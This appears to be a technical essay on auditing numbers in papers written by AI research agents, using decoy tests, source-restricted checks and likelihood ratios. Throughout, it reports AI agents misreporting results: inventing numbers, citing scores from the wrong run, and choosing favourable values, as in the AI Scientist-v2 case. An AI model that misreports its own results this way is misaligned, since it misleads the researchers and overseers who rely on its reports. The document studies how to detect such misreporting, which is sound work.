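The decoy results weaken Alfaqeeh and colleagues' argument that agents mostly misreport real results, because most invented numbers would also appear somewhere in the files. Their evidence is the 47 wrong-source claims, which make up 89% of the unsupported claims, or 81% after weighting the sample to represent all claims. If an agent had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, about 46 would still have matched an entry at the decoy rate of 87.4%. The actual number of matches was 50, well within the range that chance could produce.

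The annotators may also have mistaken some coincidental matches for the real source of a number. When dozens of entries match an invented number, the program lists those with the most relevant descriptions first, and one of them may well look like the source of a copying mistake.

The decoy test offers better evidence that agents copied some of the numbers. Of the 53 unsupported claims, 16 outscored all ten of their decoys. Invented numbers did this only 3.8% of the time, so chance would account for about two of the 16. The researchers included extra certified claims in the sample, which makes 16 somewhat too high, but that can't explain most of the difference between 16 and two.

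The remaining 37 claims could have been copied or invented. A third of the traceable claims also failed the decoy test, so failing it doesn't show that an agent invented a number. The results therefore support the conclusion that misattribution happens regularly in this benchmark, but they don't establish that it accounts for four in five unsupported numbers.

The researchers could test this further by mixing decoys with the real claims and having annotators label all of them without knowing which were which. If annotators labelled most of the decoys "wrong source", and found explanations for them as plausible as those for the real claims, that label would be poor evidence of copying.

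### Applying the checker to more papers

The program completed its checks on 99 submissions with 14,577 eligible claims. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in papers by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 63% of those in papers by GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 8% to 17% for the other seven agents. The figure for Astra is based on just four submissions and 113 claims.

Only 1.3% of decoys passed the same check, so chance matches can explain little of even the lowest figure. The difference between agents doesn't seem to come from the checker either, since it certified about half of the hand-labeled traceable claims both for Sol and for the other agents combined.

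The checker differed most from a plain value search on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. About 99% of the numbers in its papers occurred somewhere in its result files, but the checker certified only 14%. The original judge had rated Opus 5.5's integrity almost as highly as Sol's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that the judge looked at only a few prominent numbers in each paper, and that Opus 5.5 usually reported those correctly. They read 14 of its uncertified claims. Some were traceable, and the agent had apparently calculated others while writing, but the sample is too small to show which was more common.

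### Using a language model as the checker

A language model can recognize that two descriptions mean the same thing even when they share few words. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Opus 5.5 the same labeling guide, context and three top-ranked entries as the human annotators. They compared its answers with the strict checker's on 129 labeled results that they hadn't used for tuning, 94 of which were traceable.

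| Method | Claims accepted | Traceable among them | Share of all traceable claims found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict checker | 57 | 51 (89%) | 54% |
| Language model | 102 | 91 (89%) | 97% |
| Both accept | 52 | 51 (98%) | 54% |

The language model accepted many more of the correct claims than the strict checker did, and the claims it accepted were just as likely to be correct. But across all 211 labeled results, it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported claims, while the strict checker accepted seven. All 19 were wrong-source claims, so the model found a matching value but failed to detect that it belonged to a different result.

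An auditor can accept the claims that pass both the checker and the language model, and use the model to decide which of the others to examine first. Of the claims that the model labeled traceable but the checker hadn't certified, 80% were traceable.

The researchers didn't measure how often the language model accepts decoys, so it is hard to know how well it would reject coincidental matches. Its results on wrong-source claims give some reason for concern. The researchers could test this by changing each claim's value, retrieving the three best entries for the new value and asking the model the same question.

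They also tried replacing the word-overlap score with one based on sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's general meaning. With its threshold chosen to match the strict checker's precision in development, the embedding version found only 20 of the 94 traceable claims. General meaning is a poor guide to file keys, because the keys for a mean and a standard deviation may differ by only one abbreviation.

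### Do the decoys resemble real fabrications?

A decoy rate is useful only if fabricated values match the log about as often as the decoys do. Choosing decoys close to the reported value helps because they fall in the same range of logged values. If real accuracies cluster around 87%, decoys for a claim of 87.4% will fall in that cluster, and so will most plausible fabricated values.

By contrast, *Square Kilometre Array Science Data Challenge 1* (2020) used random positions to measure chance matches between lists of objects in the sky. It copied each list a team submitted, gave every object random coordinates, and compared the copy with the true catalogue. An auditor could similarly choose decoy accuracies at random between 60% and 100%. This would show how often an arbitrary accuracy matches, but it would probably understate how often a plausible one does.

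Nearby decoys can also give too low a rate. Changing the last digit of 0.1000 to 7 gives 0.1007, which doesn't match the many settings of exactly 0.1. An invented round number is therefore more likely to match than its decoy.

Small test sets cause a different problem. On 500 examples, accuracy is always a multiple of 0.2%. If the claim is 87.4%, the ten decoys at even distances, from 86.4% to 88.4%, are all possible scores. But the held-back decoy is 88.1%, which no single run could produce. The measured rate would then understate the chance of a match for a fabricator who chose a possible score. An auditor can reduce this problem by holding back several decoys at both odd and even distances.

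A "nearby" decoy can also be far from the claim when the claim has few digits. Adding seven units in the last decimal place changes 0.8749 to 0.8756, an increase of less than 0.1%, but it changes 1.2 to 1.9, an increase of 58%. A decoy that far from the claim may fall in a range where the log has far fewer or far more values.

Another option is to take values from other papers. Protein researchers use a similar method called entrapment, in which they add real sequences from a species that isn't in the sample. *Benchmarking Software for DDA-PASEF Immunopeptidomics* compared plant sequences with the decoys that several programs generated themselves. At the same estimated error rate of 1%, the plant sequences led to more accepted matches for every program, so the choice of decoys changed how reliable the same software appeared.

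A log auditor could replace an accuracy with one from another paper on a similar task. Such values include the round numbers and typical scores that authors report, so they may resemble fabrications more closely than 0.1007 does. The nine papers on each problem in *Into the Unknown* would provide plenty of candidates. But all nine agents started with the same code and data, so a number from one paper could match another agent's log because both measured the same baseline, not by chance. Papers on unrelated problems avoid this, but their values may fall in the wrong range.

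The auditor could also leave the values unchanged and shuffle the labels. In a table of test accuracies, for example, a program could swap the scores of the baseline and the proposed method. Both numbers are still in the log, so the search-anywhere check would accept them. A checker that uses descriptions should reject them, and its pass rate shows how often it accepts misattributed numbers. That rate depends on which labels the program swaps, because two accuracies from the same column are much harder to tell apart than an accuracy and a running time.

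| Type of decoy | What its pass rate estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby value | Chance matches for inventions close to the reported number | Misses round settings and may fall on impossible scores |
| Value from another paper | Chance matches for plausible numbers chosen without seeing this log | Both papers may contain the same genuine result |
| Shuffled label | Acceptance of misattributed numbers | Depends on how similar the swapped claims are |

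A decoy rate can show that a check is unreliable even if the auditor suspects that the rate is too low. *Fusion Entrapment Enables Unbiased Assessment of False Discovery Rate Control* makes this point about methods in protein research that detect only some of the false matches. If such a method finds too many errors, the software being tested has failed, but a low count doesn't prove that the software works. The 87.4% rate for the search-anywhere check is high enough to reject that check, whether or not real fabrications match somewhat more often. The 1.3% rate for the strict checker is less conclusive, because the rate could be higher for round numbers or for scores on small test sets.

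## How does requiring a specific run, metric and split change the result?

When an auditor searches a whole log, most chance matches come from entries the claim could not refer to, such as results of other methods or scores from half-trained models. The auditor can exclude these entries by deciding, before looking at any values, which run, metric, split and, where needed, checkpoint the claim must match. This combination is the claim's *named source*.

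### The procedure

1. Read the claim, its table labels and the methods section, and write down the run, metric, split and checkpoint. Also write down the aggregation, meaning whether the number is a single result, an average over seeds or something else.
2. Find the entries that fit this description from the log's file names, keys and settings, with the values hidden.
3. Record the choice.
4. Look up the value, or calculate it if the claim is an average.
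5. Compare it with the claim, using the half-unit rounding rule.

Suppose a paper reports that "our method reaches 87.4% test accuracy, averaged over five seeds" (an invented example). The auditor's notes might look like this:

| Detail | Source to look up | Where the auditor learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | Five seeds of the proposed method's final configuration | Table row and configuration files |
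| Metric | Accuracy | The sentence |
| Split | Test | The sentence |
| Checkpoint | The one with the best validation accuracy in each run | Methods section |
| Aggregation | Average | The sentence |

The five accuracies are 86.8%, 87.4%, 87.9%, 86.5% and 87.2%. Their average rounds to 87.2%, which doesn't match the claimed 87.4%. A search of the whole log would have found a match, because the second seed scored 87.4%.

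*ScientistOne* describes a real case of this kind. AI Scientist-v2, a research agent from the company Sakana AI, tries many versions of a program and submits one of them. One of its papers reported a score of 25.39, but the submitted version had scored 22.79. The higher score came from the results file for a different version, which the agent had made to test the effect of removing one component. The program that wrote the paper had received summaries from every stage of the search and picked a more favorable score. Four of the seven AI Scientist-v2 papers that failed the score check had this problem. Searching the logs for 25.39 would have found a match, while looking up the submitted version's score exposes the error.

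### Why the auditor must choose the source first

Suppose the auditor searches for 87.4, finds it in run 137, and only then asks whether the claim could refer to that run. There will often be a reason to think so. The run may have a name like "final_v2", or it may be a rerun after a bug fix. But if the number had turned up in run 52, the auditor would have looked for a reason to accept run 52. Every entry the auditor would have accepted counts as a candidate, so the chance-match rate is almost as high as in the original search.

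The same thing happens on a smaller scale when an auditor looks up the final checkpoint, finds no match, and tries the best checkpoint and then the validation split. Each attempt adds a candidate. This is acceptable if the auditor lists the alternatives in advance and counts them all, since three alternatives only triple the expected number of chance matches. Alternatives the auditor thinks of along the way are much harder to correct for.

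Audit instructions can encourage the mistake of searching for the reported value first. One set, *paper claim audit*, tells the auditor to ask of each claim, "Which result file contains this number?" Taken literally, that question starts the search from the value. It would be safer to determine which file *should* contain the result before opening it. The word-overlap checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built also starts from the value, since it scores only entries that already agree with the claim. It therefore needs decoys to show how often it accepts a false match.

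You can test whether a program chooses the source before comparing values by changing the number in the claim and running the selection again. If the program picks one entry for 87.4% and another for 88.1%, it is using the value to choose the source.

### An example with 100,000 entries

Suppose a project has 200 runs, and each run records five metrics on two splits at 50 checkpoints. The log holds 200 × 5 × 2 × 50 = 100,000 entries. If their values are spread evenly between 60% and 100%, each has a 0.25% chance of matching an invented number reported to one decimal place.

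| Details fixed in advance | Entries left | Expected chance matches | Chance-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 250 | nearly 100% |
| Run | 500 | 1.25 | 71% |
| Run and metric | 100 | 0.25 | 22% |
| Run, metric and split | 50 | 0.125 | 12% |
| Run, metric, split and checkpoint | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.25% |

Naming the run removes 99.5% of the candidate entries, but an invented number still matches one of the rest more often than not. The auditor needs the other details too, and those with the most alternatives reduce chance matches the most. When only the run is unspecified, 200 entries remain and the chance-match rate is 39%, compared with two entries and 0.5% when only the split is unspecified.

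That ranking applies only to fabricated numbers. If an author reports a training accuracy as a test accuracy, only the split is wrong, so a check that ignores the split will always accept the claim.

The example assumes that all 100,000 values share one range, which real metrics rarely do. Suppose that only two of the five metrics are percentages between 60 and 100, and that the other three, such as a loss, a running time and a memory reading, never fall in that range. An invented accuracy then has 100 expected matches in the whole log instead of 250, and 0.5 instead of 1.25 after the auditor names the run. Naming the metric as well reduces the figure to 0.25 in both cases, but the reduction is smaller when the ranges differ because most of the wrong metrics couldn't have matched anyway.

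Checkpoints of one run also tend to have similar scores. If the last 20 checkpoints all lie within the same percentage point, an invented accuracy in that range has about an 86% chance of matching at least one of them, far higher than the 12% in the table.

### Inventing a number close to the truth

An invented number can match even a single entry by chance more than 0.25% of the time, because an author may know roughly what the method achieves. Suppose the number is equally likely to fall anywhere within two points of the true result. That range is 4 points wide and the match window is 0.1 points wide, so the number matches about 2.5% of the time, ten times the rate in the table. Reporting two decimals lowers the chance of a match to 0.25%.

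A table of 20 such invented numbers would contain 0.5 coincidental matches on average, but an unrestricted search of the same log would probably find matches for all 20.

A chance match also does less harm when the run, metric, split and checkpoint are specified than when any log entry can count. If an invented number matches the value logged for the right run, metric, split and checkpoint, it is the correct result to the reported precision. The author didn't obtain it honestly, but readers who rely on it won't be misled.

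### Three systems that restrict the source

Several AI research systems already limit where a reported number may come from. The system in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) requires an identifiable run, and *ScientistOne* requires a log line. AutoResearchClaw, by Liu and colleagues, limits the match to one experimental condition (one method or setting under comparison).

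| System | Where a number may come from | Who chooses the source | How the check compares values |
|---|---|---|---|
| EviBound | One run | The agents, before the run starts | An optional check that a logged metric is within a set range |
| AutoResearchClaw | One condition | Not explained | The number must match the registry for that condition |
| ScientistOne | One log line | The program that writes the paper | The two numbers must agree within 5% |

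None of these restrictions amounts to requiring a specific run, metric and split, and the researchers didn't measure how often any of the three checks accepts a wrong number.

### EviBound

Before an experiment starts, EviBound's agents write a contract that lists the run's identifier in the MLflow tracker, the expected metrics and the output files. A first check rejects contracts with missing fields or placeholders such as "TBD". After the experiment, a second check queries MLflow to verify that the run exists, has the status "FINISHED" and contains the listed files.

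Naming a run before it has produced any results is the best protection against choosing it because of its value. EviBound weakens this protection slightly by allowing up to two retries at each stage. If evidence is missing, the agents may recreate the run identifier. If a metric falls outside its range, the system sends the contract back for revision, assuming the criteria were too strict or wrongly specified.

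A larger gap is that the second check never compares the number in the report with the number in the log. In Chen's example contract, the validation loss must be between 0 and 5. A run with a logged loss of 1.234 would pass even if the report gave the loss as 0.734. One of the failures that motivated EviBound was a report of 94.3% accuracy when the metrics file contained 76.2%. The check would catch that only if the contract's range happened to exclude 76.2%. A separate protocol for outside validators does require checking that the metrics match, but it doesn't define a match.

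An auditor could use the verified identifier to search only one run. In the 100,000-entry example, that would leave 500 entries and a 71% chance that a reported number matches at least one of them by coincidence.

Chen tested three versions of the system on eight tasks. Without either check, the agents claimed success on all eight and had evidence for none, though logging was optional in that version. Chen counts two false claims for the version with only the second check and none for the full system. The full system verified seven tasks and blocked the other because that task's contract contained a placeholder.

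The comparison between the last two versions is weaker than it looks. Chen defines a false claim as one that the system marks as verified when the evidence is missing. The second check had rejected both claims in question, so in those cases the first check saved computing time but did not stop any more false claims. The tasks also tested for the presence of files, fields and identifiers, and none tested whether a wrong number from a real, finished run would be marked as verified.

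### AutoResearchClaw

AutoResearchClaw fills its main tables directly from its registry of results, so those cells need no search and can't match by chance. Numbers that the language model writes into sentences can, because the system looks them up among the registered values for the same condition.

As a rough example, suppose a registry covers ten conditions, each with five seeds and five metrics. It would hold 250 individual results and 50 averages, or 30 values per condition. If the values were spread evenly between 60% and 100%, an invented accuracy with one decimal place would match something in the full registry about 53% of the time. Restricting the check to one condition would lower that to about 7%. Requiring the right metric as well would lower it to about 1.5%, but Liu and colleagues mention only the condition.

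The paper doesn't give the matching tolerance or explain how the program decides which condition a sentence refers to. Both affect the chance-match rate, so readers can't calculate that rate from the paper.

Liu and colleagues tested the system with and without the check. They ran it up to three times on each of ten topics and kept the best paper for each. With the check, three of the ten papers scored high enough for acceptance, and a manual audit found no fabrication in the selected papers. Without it, five scored high enough, but three of those contained values that appeared in no measurement record.

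This is good evidence that the check stops some fabrication. However, the test removed the whole check, so it doesn't show how much restricting it to one condition contributes. The audit also seems to have been a search for values missing from the records, which would not catch an invented number that happened to match a recorded one.

Naming the condition can't help catch a misattributed number if every condition has the same value. In one of the system's experiments, the recorded bias was exactly zero for all eight ways of choosing a model. The resulting paper passed the number check because the zeros were real measurements, although they couldn't be used to tell which method was better. Swapping any two rows of that table would not have created a mismatch.

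The condition's name may also misdescribe what ran. When *ScientistOne* adapted AutoResearchClaw to its own benchmark, the methods section agreed with the code in only 3 of 15 papers. The program that wrote the papers made up algorithm names from the experiment's metadata, without information about how the code worked. A number can therefore match the right condition while the paper describes a different algorithm.

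Only 5 of 12 AutoResearchClaw papers passed a score check that reran the submitted code. The causes of the seven failures included missing helper files, a modified scoring program and random variation between runs, so the failures don't mean that those papers contained invented numbers. A reported number can match the original log and still fail to reproduce elsewhere.

### ScientistOne

The log-line requirement in *ScientistOne* is the narrowest restriction of the three. As the writing program drafts the paper, it tags each numerical sentence with the log line that supports it. Meng and Pfister (2026), in *Science One Framework*, contrast this with agents that generate a paper and then try to link its facts to evidence. The system also keeps the evaluator's outputs in a read-only record, which should prevent the writing program from changing its own evidence.

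Across 15 papers, the check found 639 numerical claims, and 627 of them (98.1%) agreed with the cited line to within 5%. The researchers inspected the 12 failures by hand and concluded that at most two to four were genuine mismatches. They don't report doing the same for the 627 that passed.

Those passes may include several kinds of error. The writing program can see the log when it picks a line to cite, so it could choose one because its value matches the reported number. A single line may also contain several numbers, such as a step, a loss and an accuracy, and the check could match the wrong one. The check apparently doesn't compare the words around the numbers, so it could accept a validation score for a claim about the test split.

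The 5% tolerance would also let some real errors pass. In one of the AI Scientist-v2 papers that took their scores from the wrong version of the program, the score was off by only 4.7%, so it would have passed even if the auditor had checked it against the correct version. For an accuracy near 87%, any invented number within two points of the true value would pass.

Meng and Pfister set a higher standard in principle, requiring every claim to have a chain of evidence and every chain to support its claim. The numerical check tests the first requirement directly, but it tests the second only by checking whether two numbers are close.

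### What a 98% pass rate means

A high pass rate can mean nearly all the numbers are right or the check accepts nearly anything. The search-anywhere check of Alfaqeeh and colleagues matched 93% to 99% of each agent's claims on average, but it also accepted 87% of deliberately wrong numbers.

Suppose a check passes a share *f* of the unsupported claims. The rest of them fail, so

number of unsupported claims ≈ genuine failures / (1 − *f*).

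The number of unsupported claims in *ScientistOne*, estimated from its two to four genuine mismatches, depends heavily on *f*. If *f* is 22%, the earlier estimate for evenly spread accuracies, about three to five of the 639 claims were unsupported. If *f* is about 97%, as in the earlier bell-curve example, between 67 and 133 were unsupported, or up to one in five.

These figures are illustrations, since the papers were mostly about computer systems and reported costs and other scores. They show only that the pass rate can't settle the question without a measurement of *f*. The system also uses the same verifier to find and rewrite unsupported sentences before it finishes a paper, so a high pass rate is partly a result of that editing.

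The separate score check provides better evidence. All 12 of the system's papers that the researchers could check this way passed. This is a reason to trust the main scores, but the check covers only one number per paper, while the 639 claims average about 43 per paper.

The researchers could measure *f* with decoys in two ways. They could change the number in a tagged sentence and keep the tag, to see how many wrong values the 5% tolerance accepts. A decoy that differs by a few units in the last digit would almost always pass. They could also remove the tag and ask the writing program to find a source for the altered sentence. If it often found a line that passed, the tags on the real claims would be weak evidence.

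### When the paper doesn't identify the source

Papers usually name methods and datasets instead of runs. The auditor can often identify the run by comparing the settings in the paper with the configuration files, or by checking which run used the submitted version of the code. Sometimes several runs fit equally well, for example because the author repeated an experiment after fixing a bug. The auditor should then list all of them before looking at their values. If twelve entries in the 100,000-entry example are eligible, an invented number would match at least one of them by chance about 3% of the time, or more often if it is close to the real results.

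File keys can be ambiguous too, since "eval_acc" might refer to the validation or the test split and "score" could be almost any metric. The best way to find out is to read the code that writes the value. An auditor who instead picks the meaning that makes the number match is choosing the source after seeing the value.

Papers can also be wrong about the metric. *ScientistOne* mentions a paper that reported a cost in dollars per transfer, while the evaluator produced a combined score. Another paper treated a cost as a metric where higher is better, so the baseline's 1,035.1 looked like the best result when it was the worst. Such a number could still match its source exactly, so the auditor should also record whether higher or lower values are better.

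Running several seeds creates another ambiguity, because the reported number could be the average, the best result or the median. *paper claim audit* gives the example of a paper that reports "achieves 90.2%" when that is the best of five seeds and the average is 87.1%. It tells the auditor to check whether the paper specifies which one it used. If it doesn't, the auditor can calculate all three and report which one matches. Reporting that the number matches only the best seed, and that the paper doesn't mention this, is more useful than a pass or fail.

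Sometimes the auditor knows which run, metric and split a number came from, but nobody saved the value. This is likely wherever records are as incomplete as those Lee and colleagues found. The auditor shouldn't substitute a similar entry, such as the same run's validation score. If the checkpoint still exists, evaluating it again on the test split may recover the missing number.

### Pointers from the author

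A pointer to a run or log line saves the auditor a lot of work, but the person or program under audit may have chosen it dishonestly or carelessly. In the 100,000-entry example, an author who invented an accuracy could cite any of about 250 matching entries, and an auditor who looked up the cited entry would always find the reported number there.

The auditor should work out from the paper's wording which run, metric and split a number came from before opening the author's pointer to the logs. If the pointer leads to the same place, it is useful. If it leads to a different run, metric or split, the value shouldn't count as a match, however close it is. Pointers that existed before the result, such as the run identifiers in EviBound's contracts, deserve more trust than those an author adds while writing.

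Some tools check that the file linked to a claim hasn't changed, but not that it's the right file. SciTeX's *The verify_claim Consumer Contract* documents a function that looks up a registered claim by its identifier or its location in the paper. According to the source code, SciTeX then checks that the linked file exists and that its hash, a short fingerprint of the contents, is unchanged. This can reveal that someone edited the results after registering the claim.

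### When the verdict should be "unresolved"

An audit with only two verdicts forces the auditor to count missing evidence as either support or contradiction. A third verdict avoids this:

| What the auditor finds | Verdict |
|---|---|
| One source fits the wording, and its value agrees | Match |
| One source fits the wording, and its value disagrees | Mismatch |
| Several sources fit, and all of them agree with the claim | Match |
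| Several sources fit, and none of them agrees | Mismatch |
| Several sources fit, and only some agree | Unresolved |
| The source is clear, but the log has no value for it | Unresolved |
| The auditor can't tell which source the claim refers to | Unresolved |

An ambiguous claim doesn't always need an unresolved verdict. If a paper doesn't specify which of three runs it used, and none of them comes close to the reported number, the auditor can reject the claim.

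A missing value can count as a mismatch too. Chen gives the example of a report that training converged when the log shows the program ran out of memory. If a run crashed before it evaluated anything on the test split, it can't have produced the reported test accuracy.

In other cases, evidence is missing for innocent reasons. AutoResearchClaw refuses to draft a paper when it finds no usable metrics, which accounted for 11 of the 13 invalid runs that Liu and colleagues examined. The causes included missing software, datasets that wouldn't load and experiments too large for the time available. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the refusal doesn't distinguish between these causes, and propose that the system state the reason in the draft. An auditor should likewise state why each unresolved claim lacks evidence.

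An auditor should also report the number of unresolved claims with any pass rate. Suppose that out of 50 claims, 30 match, 4 don't match and 16 are unresolved. The pass rate is 88% without the unresolved claims and 60% with them. Reporting only the 88% would reward authors who save few records, because a claim with no recorded value rarely produces a mismatch.

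## How much does a match tell an auditor?

A match supports a claim only if supported claims match more often than unsupported ones do. The *likelihood ratio* measures this difference. It is how many times more probable a match is if the claim is supported than if it is not:

likelihood ratio = P(match | supported) / P(match | not supported),

where the vertical bar means "given that the claim is". With a ratio of 1, a match leaves the auditor exactly as uncertain as before.

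The auditor also needs the *prior odds*, which are the odds that the claim is supported before anyone looks at the log. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio gives the *posterior odds*, which take the match into account:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Odds of 4 to 1 are the same as a probability of 4/5, or 80%. In an example from *Statistical Issues*, a chapter of the US National Research Council's 1996 report on DNA evidence, other evidence puts the odds that two DNA samples came from the same person at 1 to 2, and a match with a likelihood ratio of 10,000 raises them to 5,000 to 1.

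### Two checks compared

In the decoy tests by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the search-anywhere check accepted every traceable claim and about 88% of wrong values. A match therefore multiplies the odds that a claim is supported by 1/0.88, or about 1.14. Their strict checker certified 34% of traceable claims and 1.3% of wrong values, so certification multiplies the odds by 0.34/0.013, or about 26.

The likelihood ratio of 26 is approximate. The researchers' 95% interval for the 34% runs from 24% to 47%, which by itself would put the ratio anywhere from 18 to 36. A ratio of 26 also doesn't mean that the odds of support are 26 to 1, because those odds depend on the prior odds too. The National Academies call the equivalent mistake in court the prosecutor's fallacy.

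Both ratios compare supported claims with chance matches and do not cover misattribution. A misattributed number comes from the log, so the search-anywhere check always finds it, and the ratio for that kind of error is exactly 1.

The hand-labeled claims give a rough answer for the strict checker. About two-thirds of the claims in the held-out submissions were traceable, or odds of 2 to 1. Among certified claims, the share was 95%, or 19 to 1, after weighting the sample to represent all claims. Certification therefore multiplied the odds that a claim was traceable by about nine when most unsupported claims were misattributed. This estimate is very uncertain because only two of the 29 certified claims were wrong. At the lower end of the researchers' interval, 85% of certified claims would be traceable, and certification would multiply the odds by less than three.

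If supported claims always match, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by the chance-match rate. If an invented accuracy has a 0.25% chance of agreeing with one entry named in advance, the ratio is 400. If the author knew the true result to within two points, the ratio falls to 40.

### FabScore and the prior odds

Earlier audits of similar papers can suggest what the prior odds should be. Chen and colleagues provide one estimate from FabScore, which uses a coding agent (a language model that can read files and run commands) to check a paper against its code:

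1. The agent extracts the numerical results from the paper's tables and results sections, along with figure labels.
2. It reads the code and any stored results, looking for contradictions.
3. If that doesn't settle a claim, it runs the experiment.
4. It gives each claim one of six verdicts.

The researchers checked 144 AI-generated papers this way. Three automated research systems produced 90 of them, and the other 54 were submissions to a 2025 conference for papers with AI as the primary author.

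| Verdict | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | Code or execution supports the claim | 50.0% |
| No code files, or insufficient evidence (two verdicts) | The agent couldn't check the claim | 28.8% |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from the paper | 1.4% |
| Experiment fabrication | The code follows a different procedure from the paper | 16.8% |
| Result fabrication | The reported result differs from what the code produces | 3.0% |

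The last three verdicts add up to a fabrication rate of 21.2%. This rate includes more than numbers that no experiment produced. For example, 24% of the experiment fabrications involved a wrong formula or metric. A program with a wrong formula still produces a number and may save it to the log. The reported number would then match the log because it came from there, even though the paper misdescribes it.

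The rate may also be too low. Human reviewers checked the 144 fabrications that the agent, Claude Code, had flagged in 30 of the papers and confirmed 142. Another agent, Codex, flagged 337 claims in the same test, and reviewers confirmed 270, so Claude Code seems to have missed many fabrications. The researchers chose Claude Code because it wrongly flagged fewer claims, and they didn't measure how many fabrications it missed.

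### From 79% to 81%

Suppose, for illustration, that 212 of 1,000 claims are fabricated numbers and the other 788 are supported. All 788 supported claims match something in the log, and so do about 187 of the fabricated ones. Supported claims make up 788 of the 975 matches, so finding a claim's number in the log raises the probability that the claim is supported from about 79% to about 81%.

These figures don't describe any real set of papers. The 21.2% and the 88% come from different samples, the two studies define an unsupported claim differently, and the calculation counts a claim as supported if FabScore couldn't check it. Without those unchecked claims, the calculation would give an increase from 70% to 73%.

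The prior matters more than the match. Across the five groups of papers that Chen and colleagues examined, the fabrication rate ranged from 0.4% to 53.6%:

| Assumed fabrication rate | Supported before the check | After a match anywhere | After certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 99.6% | 99.6% | nearly 100% |
| 21.2% | 78.8% | 80.9% | 99.0% |
| 53.6% | 46.4% | 49.6% | 95.8% |

The last column uses the ratio of 26, so it applies only if the unsupported claims are fabricated numbers. With the ratio of nine from the hand-labeled claims, certification would raise 78.8% to about 97% and 46.4% to about 89%.

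### Five numbers in one row

A table row gives the auditor several numbers to check together. Suppose a row contains five fabricated percentages with one decimal place, and the log holds 1,000 entries spread evenly between 60% and 100%. Each number has a 92% chance of matching somewhere (91.8% before rounding). If the matches are independent, the chance that all five match is

0.918⁵ ≈ 0.65.

A fabricated row passes this test about two times in three, so passing it has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5.

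The result is very different if all five numbers must come from one run. Suppose the 1,000 entries are five metrics from each of 200 runs, and each number in the row must match the right metric. Any one entry agrees with an invented number 0.25% of the time. If the metrics are unrelated, the chance that at least one run matches the whole row is about

200 × 0.0025⁵ ≈ 0.00000000002,

or one in 50 billion.

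However, metrics from the same run are usually related. For example, accuracy and balanced accuracy (the average of the per-class accuracies) are identical on a test set with the same number of examples in each class, so someone fabricating both results needs to invent only one number.

Let *c* be the chance that each further number in the row matches a run, given that the earlier ones do. The expected number of runs that match the whole row is then 200 × 0.0025 × *c*⁴, which gives:

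| Chance that each further number matches | Chance that some run matches the whole row |
|---|---|
| 0.25% (unrelated metrics) | 1 in 50 billion |
| 10% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 50% | 3% |
| 100% (the first number determines the rest) | 39% |

The auditor can roughly estimate *c* from the log by finding runs that agree on one metric and counting how often they also agree on the next. If the paper reports averages over seeds, all five numbers must come from the same set of seeds instead of the same run.

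A full row can also help distinguish copying from invention, which a single number seldom does. If five loosely related numbers attributed to the proposed method all match one run of the baseline, coincidence is unlikely, and the author probably copied the wrong row. But a misattributed row matches a single run just as well as a correct one does, so the auditor still has to check that it is the right run.

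### When a number doesn't match

Because authors don't save every result, and work some out by hand, a number that matches nothing may still be real.

Call a number *genuine* if an experiment produced it, whether or not anyone saved it, and let *u* be the share of genuine numbers that are missing from the log. In the search-anywhere check, a missing number can still match some other entry by chance, much as a fabricated one can. If 12% of fabricated numbers find no match, then:

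- a fabricated number fails with probability 0.12
- a genuine number fails with probability *u* × 0.12
- the likelihood ratio for a failure is therefore *u*

The 12% cancels, so what matters is how completely the project saved its results. Starting from a 79% chance that a number is genuine, a failed search has these effects:

| Genuine numbers missing from the log | Chance that a number with no match is genuine |
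|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 10% | 27% |
| 30% | 53% |

A failed search is thus strong evidence against a claim only when the project saves nearly everything. The auditor can use the rest of the paper to judge how much was saved. If an evaluation script writes every metric to a file, and 44 of the 45 numbers in a table are there, the missing one is suspicious. If the script only prints its results and nobody kept the console output, a missing number is weak evidence. Trying a short list of permitted formulas before declaring a failure reduces *u*, because it recovers some of the values that authors calculated by hand.

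Projects differ widely in this respect. Chen and colleagues could neither verify nor reject 1.7% of the claims from FARS, the newest of the three automated systems, compared with 68.5% of the claims from accepted conference papers. Some of those claims went unresolved for other reasons, such as experiments that took too long to run.

Failing the strict checker is much weaker evidence than passing it. The checker rejects 66% of traceable claims and 98.7% of wrong values, so a failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.67 and lowers the probability that a claim is supported only from 79% to 71%.

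The strongest evidence against a claim is a recorded value that contradicts it. One FARS paper reported a difference of about 10 percentage points for a particular configuration. The results file listed 2.2 points for that configuration, so the auditor doesn't have to wonder whether someone forgot to save the result. No file in the project contained a value near 10 for any of the methods compared. Of the 206 claims that Chen and colleagues classed as result fabrications, 85.9% conflicted with stored logs or other output, 10.2% conflicted with the result of rerunning the code, and 2.9% were mathematically impossible.

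A mismatch is strong evidence against a claim only if the auditor rarely picks the wrong log entry. If the auditor picks the wrong entry for 2% of supported claims, a mismatch divides the odds of support by about 50, which lowers a 79% chance of support to 7%. If the auditor picks the wrong entry for 20% of them, the chance falls only to 43%.

### The dispute over DNA databases

Forensic scientists have argued since the 1990s about whether a match is weaker evidence when it comes from searching many records. Suppose the police have DNA from a crime scene but no suspect, so they search a database of known people and find exactly one match. The dispute is over whether that match is weaker evidence than it would be if the police had already suspected that person and tested nobody else.

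In a 1996 report, the National Academies argued that searching a DNA database makes a chance match more likely. The chance that 20 fair coins all land heads is about one in a million, so seeing this on one try would cast doubt on the coins. After enough tries, though, it is likely to happen at least once. The report therefore supports multiplying the probability of a random match by the size of the database. For a profile shared by one person in a million and a database of 1,000 people, the probability of a chance match becomes one in 1,000. A 1992 report had gone further and recommended leaving the original match out of the trial and using only additional genetic markers.

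Searching many records can greatly increase the chance of a coincidental match. *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (2021) puts the number of convicted felons with profiles in the US database at roughly 14 million. If the chance of a coincidental match with any one profile is one in a billion, the chance of finding one somewhere in the database is about 1.4%.

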